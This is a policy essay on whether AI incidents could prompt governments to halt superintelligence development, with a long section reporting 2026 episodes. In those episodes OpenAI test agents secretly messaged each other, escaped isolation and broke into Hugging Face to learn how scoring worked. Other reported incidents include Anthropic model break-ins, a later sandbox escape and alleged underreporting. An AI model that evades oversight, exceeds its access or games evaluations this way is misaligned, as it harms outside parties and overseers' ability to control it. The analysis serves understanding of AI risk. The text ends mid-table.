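The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* judges the response to Covid-19 by what governments did to prevent another pandemic. Before 2020, some biosecurity experts had warned that a laboratory accident could start a pandemic. They worried especially about gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Scientists still disagree about whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a small chance that such research had killed millions should have been enough to ban the riskiest kind. They think a ban would have sacrificed little, because few researchers do this work and its benefits have been negligible. Yet as of August 2025 the research continued "largely unfettered" around the world, and they suspect that political quarrels over the virus's origin had made a ban harder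 to achieve.

They acknowledge in a note that the United States seemed inclined to stop funding the research. In May 2025 Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function work in countries such as China and Iran, and a pause in such funding at home until officials had written new rules. This was a real response, but it came five years after the pandemic began, from an administration that already favored the theory that the virus came from a laboratory. The order mainly affects research that the American government pays for. Other countries did not have to follow, and a virus that escaped from one of their laboratories could still spread worldwide.

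The United States had already paused funding for this research in October 2014, after several accidents in government laboratories. Workers had handled live anthrax that they thought was dead, and someone had found old vials of smallpox in a storage room. The pause covered influenza, SARS and MERS, and lasted until December 2017. A few accidents that killed nobody and had obvious causes thus led to a pause within months, while a pandemic of uncertain origin took five years to produce one. Whether people agree about the cause of a disaster seems to matter more here than its size.

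Preparation for the next pandemic has a similar record. In September 2021 the White House proposed a $65 billion plan for vaccines, tests and protective equipment, about 3 percent of the cost of the CARES Act. Congress never approved the money. In December 2022 it passed a smaller law that created a White House office for pandemic preparedness, but by mid-2025 that office had lost nearly all its staff. In August 2025 the health department canceled 22 projects worth nearly $500 million to develop mRNA vaccines, the type developed so quickly in 2020. Some improvements survived, such as the national program, begun in September 2020, for detecting viruses in sewage.

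Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) began negotiating a pandemic agreement in December 2021 and adopted it on May 20, 2025, by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. They left the hardest question, how countries that share samples of a new virus would get access to the vaccines made from them, to an annex due in May 2026. No country could sign the agreement until members had adopted the annex. The agreement does not ban risky virus research. The United States gave a year's notice in January 2025 and left the WHO in January 2026.

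These facts mostly support Yudkowsky and Soares, but the comparison with AI has limits. A ban on gain-of-function research would affect a few laboratories, so the failure to agree on one is a bad sign for a halt that would affect some of the world's richest companies. But that failure may be partly because few voters have heard of the research and few politicians would gain anything by banning it. Far more people would notice a halt to AI, so it would have more opponents but could also have more supporters.

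The two readings of the pandemic are compatible, since Aschenbrenner describes March 2020 and Yudkowsky and Soares describe the years that followed.

### 11 September and the war that followed

MIRI offers its third example, the Iraq war, partly as encouragement. If an attack by terrorists based mainly in Afghanistan could lead to the overthrow of Iraq's largely unrelated government, a small AI disaster might lead to a ban on superintelligence even if the system that caused it was far from superintelligent.

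The record supports their claim that some officials already wanted the war. A 1998 act of Congress made it American policy to support removing Iraq's leader, Saddam Hussein. Within days of the attacks, Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, was arguing for action against Iraq. President George W. Bush went to war in Afghanistan first, on October 7, 2001, and invaded Iraq in March 2003. The official commission on the attacks later found no evidence that Iraq had helped al-Qaeda carry out attacks on the United States.

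The invasion took 18 months to arrange, however. The attacks alone did not persuade Congress, which authorized the war only in October 2002, after a long campaign by the administration that relied mainly on the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. After an AI incident, people who want a halt would need a similar campaign in more than one country. The United States could invade Iraq without the agreement of other major powers, but it could not force China to stop developing AI without risking a much larger war.

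The Iraq war also shows the danger of using a shock to justify a policy only weakly linked to it. When inspectors found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, support for the war fell, and many people concluded that the government had misled them. If a simple AI agent shut down a port and politicians used the accident to ban superintelligence, companies would soon point out that the agent was nothing like a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the danger from superintelligence, unlike the Iraqi weapons, is real. But voters could not check that for themselves, and a halt that has to last for decades needs supporters who understand the reasons for it.

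MIRI does not mention the most obvious domestic result of the attacks, which was many lasting measures to prevent more of them. On November 19, 2001, ten weeks after the hijackings, Bush signed a law that created a federal agency to screen airline passengers. The government thus took over work that had mostly been done by private companies hired by the airlines. Airlines also had to strengthen cockpit doors. A year later Congress created the Department of Homeland Security. Both the agency and the department still exist.

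### Emergency action, prevention and policies with advocates

Covid-19 is strong evidence that shocks produce fast emergency action more easily than lasting prevention. Airport screening after 11 September is a clear exception. The cause of the hijackings was obvious, the remedy dealt directly with it, and no foreign government had to agree. Passengers also saw the new checks every time they flew, so a politician who proposed to abolish them would have had to explain why. None of this was true of laboratory safety after Covid-19. It would be partly true of AI. An incident with a clear cause might lead to permanent testing rules for the kind of system involved, but a worldwide limit on training would still depend on foreign governments and would address a danger nobody had yet seen.

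All three cases include policies that had advocates before the shock. Bush and other scientists had already won the argument for a reorganized bomb program before Pearl Harbor, and the attack brought the money. A commission led by two former senators recommended something like the Department of Homeland Security early in 2001, to little effect until the September 11 attacks. This is a good reason to prepare draft laws and treaties, as MIRI and others have done. But governments can also adopt policies that had few or no advocates beforehand. American pandemic plans had discussed closing schools and canceling events, but hardly anyone had proposed that whole states stay home for weeks. Governors copied that from China and Italy within days. An alarmed government might likewise improvise a shutdown of data centers that no campaigner had designed.

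A policy with advocates is not necessarily wise or suited to the event. The officials who wanted a war with Iraq were ready in 2001, as were those who wanted better airport security. After an AI incident, people who want a halt would compete with generals who want a national project and companies that want contracts for defensive AI. Judging by the history, the generals and companies would have an advantage, because the American government spent heavily to build something after Pearl Harbor, the first wave of Covid-19 and September 11.

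These three cases are limited evidence, especially since writers chose them to illustrate their arguments. All are mainly American, and each involved a large, widely remembered event. Alarms that governments forgot within a month would be just as relevant, but they are harder to find. No government in these cases agreed to give up, for decades, a valuable technology that its rivals might keep developing. The closest example is the physicists' attempt in 1939 to stop publishing, which failed when one laboratory refused to join.

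## Which kinds of AI incident could lead to a halt

Covid-19 killed many times more Americans than the September 11 attacks but led to fewer lasting measures to prevent a repeat, so the size of a shock cannot fully explain how governments respond. In 2026, researchers at MIRI listed eight criteria that they think an incident must meet to bring about effective action against superintelligence, meaning restraints strict enough to meaningfully reduce the risk of extinction, such as the halt MIRI proposes. They then tested several imagined incidents against the list.

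### The eight criteria

| Criterion | What it means | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The incident is plausible, given what people now know about AI | Governments cannot respond to something that never happens |
| Timely | It happens while prevention is still possible | A ban is useless once a dangerous AI is beyond recall |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | People ignore what they barely notice |
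| Sudden | The harm happens over a short period | People get used to harm that grows slowly |
| Unexpected | It goes well beyond what its audience thought plausible | People who saw it coming have no reason to change their minds |
| Attributed to AI | People believe that AI caused it | Otherwise they blame something else |
| Backlash | It makes people hostile to further AI development | Enthusiasm, or fear of a rival, leads to more AI |
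| Available response | A well-formed policy with well-placed advocates is ready | Governments otherwise adopt whatever looks easy |

People who discuss warning shots tend to concentrate on how shocking the event is, which the MIRI researchers think is necessary but not enough. Some of the other criteria are easy to misread. For example, whether an event is unexpected depends on who hears about it. If an AI agent emptied a bank's accounts, the finance minister might be astonished, while a security engineer who had predicted such thefts for years would not be surprised. The theft also has to go far beyond what the minister thought possible, or she may dismiss it as bad luck.

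An incident passes the attribution test if people believe AI caused it, even if the real cause was something else, such as a worn cable in a blackout. If AI did cause a blackout but investigators blamed a careless operator, the incident would fail the test.

The availability of a response depends not only on having a finished draft but also on whether governments have already tried easier policies and seen them fail, because a government that has never required safety tests will probably try those before it considers a ban. The researchers leave availability out when they grade possible incidents because it depends on what campaigners and officials have done beforehand.

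### Five imagined incidents

A pandemic that someone started with the help of AI would easily be shocking, sudden and unexpected enough, but the main difficulty would be showing that AI was involved. Scientists might never agree on where the disease came from, as with the influenza of 1918 and Covid-19, which caused between 15 million and 35 million extra deaths. Even if they traced a virus to a particular laboratory, it might look the same whether or not the staff had used AI. The company that ran the AI might have deleted the conversation, especially if the filter that should have blocked it failed to detect it. If the company had kept a record, it might prefer to hide it.

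A pandemic would also produce little backlash against AI. Scientists would use AI to fight the disease, and governments would probably spend on monitoring and vaccines. A severe pandemic might keep governments too busy to deal with AI while AI laboratories carried on at about the same speed, in which case the pandemic would fail on timeliness as well.

A halt is less likely to follow when military leaders see how much AI improves their command of a war. The US military began developing its Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors to help find targets, in 2017, and an estimated 80,000 of its personnel now use it. Image recognition made targeting ten times faster, and language models then made it another five times faster. The public sees little of this because much of it is secret, and officers have had years to get used to it. Officers also have no obvious reason to object,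 and if a rival army caught up, American generals would want to spend more.

Armed robots are much easier to picture. Quadcopter drones have hunted people in Ukraine since 2024, Russian soldiers have surrendered to machines, and in April 2026 Ukrainian forces captured a position using only unmanned vehicles. Ukraine's defense ministry counted nearly 24,500 missions by ground robots in the first three months of 2026. But each step was a modest advance on the one before, so there was no single moment of alarm. When drones dropped tear gas on crowds in 2018 and 2024, the outrage stayed regional and led to no lasting response.

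The MIRI researchers think the galvanizing incident might be robots putting down a protest in a wealthy democracy. People might still blame the police or the manufacturer and overlook the laboratories whose AI made the robots possible. Ukraine's General Staff also credits battlefield robots with cutting casualties by up to 30 percent, and voters who heard that figure might want their own army to buy some.

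The drone software case rests on a guess that AI will outdo people at programming before it outdoes them at designing hardware. New software might let one ordinary drone defeat ten others in a dogfight, or slip past the best defenses. Officials could see this as a normal improvement in weapons unless the jump was very large, for example if a small force beat a much bigger one in a real battle. Backlash is again the harder problem, because the country with the software would want more of it. Only governments that had fallen behind would have reason to resent it, and only if their spies could tell them how far behind they were.

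Of these incidents, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure would be the easiest to attribute to AI. Attackers already use AI agents, so the researchers consider it practically certain that AI will play a part in the next attack of this kind. In 2025 Anthropic detected an operation in which an agent had done most of the work itself. In a later breach of nine Mexican government agencies, the attackers' code changed so fast that AI must have been writing it. An attack that cut off water or fuel would also be hard to ignore. But people have read about cyberattacks for years, so a new one would have to do unusual damage, or depend on AI in some unfamiliar way, to surprise them.

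The most likely reaction to a cyberattack is to buy more AI for defense. After the 2025 operation, Anthropic argued that the abilities the attackers had exploited also made its model crucial to defenders. If the attacker were a hostile state, people would direct most of their anger at that state. The researchers acknowledge that repeated, severe disruption might eventually convince people that AI-assisted defense was not working. This is the most plausible path from cyberattacks to a halt, but it would take many attacks, and people might get used to them first.

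All five cases rate poorly as triggers for a backlash. The researchers leave for later work incidents in which a system escapes its developers' control, which seem the most likely to turn people against AI development itself. It would be hard to deny that AI was responsible, and the company would have no criminal to blame. The company could still promise a better model, but that would be harder to believe when it had just lost control of one.

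An escape may do too little harm to lead to a halt, or too much. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* compares an early, failed attempt by an AI to a small child's threat to kill someone, which adults find funny. It also notes that some people treat the near misses of the Cold War as proof that nuclear war was never likely. An escape that did enormous harm might leave nobody able to respond. The incident most likely to lead to a halt would fall between these extremes, such as an AI paralyzing several ports for two weeks before engineers regained control.

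### Why size is a poor guide

In 2015 hackers broke into three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off power to about 230,000 people for a few hours. The attack was technically impressive, but few people outside the security profession remember it. In 2021 criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline, which supplies gasoline and jet fuel to the southeastern United States. They reached only its billing systems, but the company shut down the pipeline and paid a $4.4 million ransom. Drivers lined up for fuel, prices jumped, and the White House intervened. The cruder attack made the stronger impression partly because it disrupted so many people's daily lives, and partly because Americans were bound to notice a shortage at home more than a blackout in Ukraine.

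*Influence of climate change and accidents on perception differs among energy technologies* reports how support for energy technologies changed on social media after accidents that reached the news. Deadly accidents involving coal or natural gas often made no visible difference. About 31 percent of the events involving hydroelectric power affected the discussion, compared with 50 percent for nuclear power, even though many of the nuclear incidents were small. Social media is a rough measure of opinion, but the results suggest that a technology's reputation can affect public reaction more than the number of deaths does. AI probably resembles nuclear power more than coal, because many people already associate AI with catastrophe. A small AI incident might therefore attract more attention than its damage alone would.

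The nuclear industry also offers the closest precedent for a national halt. In March 2011 a tsunami struck the Fukushima power plant in Japan and caused three meltdowns. *Social Acceptance of Renewable Energy Technologies in the Post-fukushima Era* describes a fundamental change in most countries' energy policies afterward, although public opinion shifted differently from one country to another. Germany and China both changed their nuclear policies, even though the accident had hurt nobody in either country. Germany had extended the lives of its reactors only months earlier, but within three months of the accident its government decided to close them all by 2022. China stopped approving new plants for about a year and a half, then went back to building them.

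Germany had a large anti-nuclear movement and had passed a law to close its reactors once before, so closing them was already a political option. It could also replace the electricity from other sources, and no rival gained a military advantage from its decision. A country that was alone in halting advanced AI development could not count on having a substitute or on its rivals gaining no military advantage. The German case shows that an accident abroad can lead a government to give up a valuable technology, but only where many people already wanted to give it up and the country could bear the loss.

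### Different incidents for different measures

An incident that does not lead to a halt may still lead to licensing or nationalization, because neither requires the incident to meet every criterion. Licensing, for example, does not require people to turn against the technology. After the Grand Canyon collision of 1956, Americans wanted safer flights and got a stronger aviation regulator, and they flew more than ever. Voters who like their AI assistants could likewise want safer AI.

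Nationalization may be easier without a backlash against AI, since a government has to think AI is worth owning. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It harmed nobody, and many Americans had already heard about Soviet advances in bombs and missiles. But it was sudden, shocking and easy to attribute, and it made Americans afraid of falling behind. Less than a year later Congress passed the National Defense Education Act to pay for science education, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. Sputnik would pass most of the MIRI researchers' tests but fail badly on backlash, so it was a good reason to build more.

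| Incident | What people would probably conclude | Measure it favors |
|---|---|---|
| A pandemic that nobody can trace to AI | Prepare better for disease | None of the three |
| An attack traced to one company's model | The company let the wrong person use it | Licensing |
| Robots used against protesters | The police should not have these weapons | A ban on that use |
| A rival wins a battle with new drone software | We are falling behind | Nationalization |
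| Foreign spies steal a leading model | The laboratories cannot protect their work | Nationalization |
| An AI escapes and does serious damage | Its developers cannot control it | A halt, or licensing if the damage is modest |

These matches are tendencies, and politicians could interpret most of the events differently. After an escape, a president might decide that a private company should not be in charge and replace it with his own officials. In *AI 2027*, evidence that a model was working against its makers led first to a committee that gave the government more control. A theft could also strengthen the case for licensing if Congress decided to require better security at every laboratory.

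The criteria also apply to different people for each measure. An event would have to be visceral and sudden for only a few officials to lead to a state project, but it would usually have to impress voters to lead to a licensing law. A worldwide halt would require an event that alarmed at least two governments. If an AI escaped from an American company and damaged only American computers, Chinese leaders might blame American carelessness. They would have more reason to negotiate if it spread through both countries.

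*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* predicts that a warning shot will slow a race only if it is severe enough to make governments impose liability on whoever causes a disaster, or windfall clauses, which oblige a winner to share extreme profits. In the paper's model, liability works because its cost falls only on the side that causes the harm, and a windfall clause works by making winning less valuable. Neither measure requires a public that wants to stop AI, and a licensing agency could include both in its conditions. But a rule that binds only American companies would not change the race with China.

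### What surveys and experiments show

*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes one of the few experiments on the subject. Some participants read about an imagined crisis in which their national security team unanimously recommended a military strike to remove a threat to the country's existence. On average, they gave a 19 percent chance that the United States and China would jointly pause AI development within the next 100 years, compared with 13 percent among participants who had not read about the crisis. The story also raised the expected chance of mutual inspections from 23 to 28 percent and of a joint research project from 13 to 20 percent.

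The combined result had a p-value of 0.04, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in 25. That is weak evidence, and the participants were predicting cooperation, not saying whether they supported it. Of those who read the story, 38 percent authorized the strike. A frightening event might therefore make people more hopeful about a deal while leaving many of them willing to attack.

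Ordinary polls can only show whether opinion changed around the time of an event. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, after ChatGPT introduced millions of people to the technology. It has hardly moved since, and was 52 percent again in late June 2026. The largest change in the series thus followed a capability milestone, although Pew asks about everyday uses of AI, not superintelligence.

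The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents came soon after that survey, but later polls do not show a comparable jump. In a January Fox News poll, 59 percent of voters thought AI was moving too quickly (RealClearPolling, *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). By late September, 64 percent of adults thought it was developing too quickly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). The share of people who thought AI had a negative effect on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent by September 20 (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). That is a small change in a poll of 1,277 people, and AI researchers and executives also gave many warnings in September. In YouGov (2025) polls, worry about AI ending the human race had already risen from 37 to 43 percent between March and June 2025, without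 a comparable break-in.

The wording of a question seems to matter more than any of these events. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until developers had proven that advanced AI was safe. In September 2026, a Politico poll offered a choice between pausing and continuing, and 48 percent chose a pause, 31 percent chose to continue and the rest did not know, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). The gap of some 15 points probably arose because people who agree that safety should come first hesitate when reminded of the alternative, rather than because support fell during a year of alarming news.

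Licensing has firmer support than a halt. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86 percent of Americans wanted independent safety standards for AI companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development without stopping it, and the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found in June that a majority of likely voters preferred rules for safe deployment to either a ban or no rules. If a new incident frightened voters, Congress could satisfy most of them with a testing law, and campaigners for a halt would have to explain why testing was not enough.

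An incident might also affect one party much more than the other. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with this worry rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent by September 2026. The share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent, so their answers changed little during three years of news about AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 percent of Democrats but only 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. A Republican Congress could therefore ignore a good deal of alarm without upsetting its own voters. However, Labow reports similar support in both parties for the narrower goal of keeping AI under human control.

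Many people who worry about AI care more about other issues. Before the break-in, Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27 percent of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A legislator loses few votes by neglecting a danger that people believe in but do not vote on. An incident could matter a great deal by making more voters rank AI among their top issues, even if the share who expect extinction stayed the same.

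*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, found that people who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to support regulation, and that political ideology made no difference. This suggests that an incident could increase support for regulation by making AI seem riskier. But the study compares different people at one time, so the link may exist because cautious people both worry more about AI and favor more regulation.

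These surveys are about the public, so they are little help in predicting a state project.

### Whether an incident has to meet all eight

Likelihood is a criterion for predicting which incidents will lead to action, and it no longer matters once an incident has happened. The other seven criteria are harder to dismiss, but some past regulation came about without all of them being met. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) credits high-profile incidents with several changes in AI policy, including the campaign against discriminatory algorithms in Britain's visa system, a law on AI in job interviews, and a California law that requires bots to identify themselves. None of these followed a disaster or a public revolt against AI. They also cost little compared with a halt.

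Governments have also sometimes adopted expensive measures without much drama. In 1987 they signed the Montreal Protocol, which restricted chemicals suspected of damaging the ozone layer. Scientists had reported a hole in the layer two years earlier. It had grown over several years, nobody had seen anyone die of it, and scientists had not yet confirmed that the chemicals were to blame. But the hole was a surprise, its possible effects frightened people, and manufacturers expected to sell substitutes. The United States also paused funding for risky virus research in 2014 without a mass movement behind the decision.

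The criteria therefore describe what makes action easier, and strength on some can make up for weakness on others. Surprise, a believable cause and an available response were present in most of these cases, but deaths and sudden harm were not. Some backlash does seem necessary for a halt, since a government will not stop a technology it wants more of, but the backlash could be limited to the officials who decide. Two presidents who each feared losing control of their own AI might agree to halt its development while most of their citizens were still enjoying it.

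The MIRI researchers test one incident at a time, which makes success look less likely than it may be. Suppose an incident has an 80 percent chance of meeting each of the seven criteria that remain after it has happened, and that all the chances are independent. The probability that it meets all seven is 0.8^7, or about 21 percent. With five such incidents, the probability that at least one meets all seven is 1 − 0.79^5, or about 69 percent. The real chances are not independent. Shocking events are often also sudden, which makes an incident more likely to meet all the criteria, but each new incident is less unexpected than the last, which makes later incidents less likely to meet them.

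The researchers accept that effective rules might come in steps, with imperfect laws along the way. Their account of an available response makes this likely, because governments prefer to try easier policies before drastic ones. One incident might produce a law that requires safety tests, and only a later one, caused by a model that had passed them, would show that testing was not enough. A halt would then take at least two incidents, far enough apart for the easier policy to fail, so the first would have to come years earlier to be timely.

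## The AI agent break-ins of 2026 and how governments responded

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's servers without being told to by a human. The attack was the first large test of how people react when an AI escapes its developers' control, a kind of incident that the MIRI researchers had not yet graded. By early December it had led to investigations, lawsuits, pauses at AI companies and a voluntary accord at the White House, but Congress had passed no comprehensive law on AI.

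### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 8, OpenAI began ExploitGym, an internal test of hacking skill, with tens of thousands of agents. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages, and by July 13 they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets.

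The agents were trying to cheat. Many had received broken tasks that nobody could solve, which the test's designers had included by mistake. They worked out the answers another way but expected the scoring program to reject answers they had not obtained legitimately. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

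The damage was modest. Agents were active inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and the company reported that the only customer content they reached was five datasets (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*). Over the following week, other agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers.

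Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20 and said so publicly the next day. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that one of the company's teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. In early July, agents overloaded an internal service until it crashed, and the leaders who dealt with the crash did not grasp what the other team had seen. They rebuilt the service and resumed testing, and by July 8 agents were back on the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that OpenAI failed to act on. OpenAI took about eight weeks to understand a warning even though it had all the records on its own computers, and officials in Washington would have had much less information.

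METR's figures are the best available, but they have limits. Three researchers, one of them from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and concentrated on the week of July 7 to 13. They had so many long transcripts that they left much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential details, though METR says the report notes every important removal. METR admits that it made some editing decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, but it stands by its conclusions.

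### The other break-ins

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organizations during tests it had set up wrongly, according to the Anadolu Agency. The tests dated back to April, and a malicious software package from one model had run on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September.

The longest list of incidents comes from a lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on November 16. His complaint mentions incidents involving Australian government websites, a public library of computer code and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. According to the complaint, OpenAI told state investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly reported only 27 cases. IBTimes UK points out that this does not mean there were 80 successful attacks, and no court has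 tested the claims. If the claims are true, the public heard of only about a third of the incidents, which is a problem for any plan that relies on alarm, because people can't react to incidents that companies keep secret.

The complaint also alleges that on September 20, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent escaped its isolated environment during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. California says OpenAI noticed within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. In August, OpenAI had said that after the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI may not have put this alert in that category, but its new safeguards did not prevent another escape.

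### What the companies paused

On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in one stage of training, reinforcement learning, for its latest models intended for release. It also held back its largest planned training run. On August 26 it published its account of the attack, which it called a "warning shot" for the company and the world. It restarted the large run two days later, according to a post it published in September. On September 3 it began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra, to selected customers.

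OpenAI mostly drew lessons about safeguards. It promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and much more computing power for systems that monitor agents' reasoning. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. It also wants defenses that work as fast as the agents, which in practice means more AI. Yudkowsky and Soares had predicted that a company would respond to an accident by promising a better model. They were partly right, but OpenAI also accepted delays to its research, at what it calls significant cost.

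Anthropic reported on August 31 that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. On September 12 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI.

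The break-ins may have changed Amodei's mind, since he had once written that support for much stronger regulation would depend on better evidence of concrete danger. But he also wrote in the essay that AI had begun to improve itself "across the industry", and that capability milestone might have led him to write much the same essay without any break-in.

After the September 20 escape, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. This was the largest response by anyone to the break-ins, and no law required it. But a voluntary pause has limits, because OpenAI decided when to start it and will decide when its safeguards are good enough to end it. The August pause lasted two weeks.

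### Investigations and stalled bills in Congress

Members of Congress reacted quickly, mostly with inquiries. On September 3, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, unveiled a House bill to create security standards for AI agents. *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) links the bill directly to the attack. A week later, the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI, calling its leaders' decisions "reckless" and citing recent warnings that AI might threaten human survival (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). Democrats also sent inquiries, and *Senators from both parties question OpenAI* (ABC News, 2026) described the response as a sign of growing concern in Washington about AI escaping human control.

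Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI" on September 30, which Altman declined to attend. Hawley argued that a company should have to pay for damage its AI causes, and a law professor testified that existing laws might already help. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that senators disagreed about whether slowing AI would give China the lead. The fictional committee in *AI 2027* was divided over the same question, which remained unsettled after a real escape.

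Liability would be a much smaller step than licensing. It would let a company train whatever it liked and would apply only after something went wrong, so it would do little about a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

Congress did not adopt even a modest law that autumn. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Both parties wanted to question OpenAI, but there was not enough support for new rules, which the president opposed.

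### The accord and its overseer

President Trump called warnings about AI safety a "hoax" early in September. On September 26 he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Three days later he met the heads of the leading AI companies at the White House, and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

The accord fits on one page. The companies agreed to four layers of control, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describe:

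- Internal controls that monitor models during training and use, and prevent them from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes problems.
- An outside auditor who checks them independently.
- An independent committee of the company's board that reads the audits and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord's wording about hacking and unintended access strongly suggests that the break-ins shaped it. But it has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised "tremendous self-policing". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and police yourselves. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

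On October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to coordinate federal AI policy. It has 120 days, until about early February 2027, to assess the risks and opportunities of AI. According to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), it will also recommend how far the government should regulate AI. Even RedState, a partisan outlet that supports the president, describes Clayton's task as a balancing act between containing AI and staying ahead of China.

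The task force adopted a charter in mid-October and asked the president's science advisers to study three areas of risk: cybersecurity and infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and control of AI models (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It had already called on companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. On October 16, three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for cases in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take. The practices cover incidents during training and testing, when the July attack happened, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026).

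On December 3 the task force met the signatories, and the White House announced deadlines. The companies agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. They would only "aim" to have a board committee meet by then, as quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These commitments are more specific than those in the accord, and an outsider could check some of them. But each company chooses its own auditor, and nothing in the accord lets the auditor or Clayton stop a training run. ControlAI's plan would give a regulator two powers that the accord lacks, to refuse a license beforehand and to switch off a model later.

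Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. By early December it had not done so.

### What was already under way

Several of the measures that might be credited to the break-ins were under way before the break-ins became public. Illinois enacted its AI audit law on July 6, ten days before Hugging Face's disclosure. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, the leading House bill on advanced AI, on July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) shows that they had published an earlier draft on June 4, so the July date alone is not evidence that the attack led to the bill.

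It is harder to tell whether the break-ins prompted the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to act. Baker Botts connects the FTC's investigation of the AI companies to the recent break-ins, but Axios reported that the investigation had started before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. The incidents probably changed what the FTC was investigating, because in October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas for documents on their recent security incidents (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, promises to enforce existing law strictly but warns that companies may use safety fears to lobby for rules that keep out competitors.

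In February, before the attack, the White House told Utah's senators that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill that would have made AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill, which had passed a committee without dissent, then died. In June, also before the attack, Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine new models before release, apparently because he was worried about their hacking abilities.

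Crowell & Moring thinks that the September accord went "in the other direction". If so, the administration proposed more government scrutiny when it had only seen what the models could do, and relied more on the companies after models had broken into someone's servers. Both schemes are voluntary, which makes the contrast smaller, but it is still evidence against the idea that a harmful incident necessarily moves a government further than a capability milestone does.

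| Measure | Date in 2026 | Connection to the July attack |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary federal review of new models | June | None; it came first |
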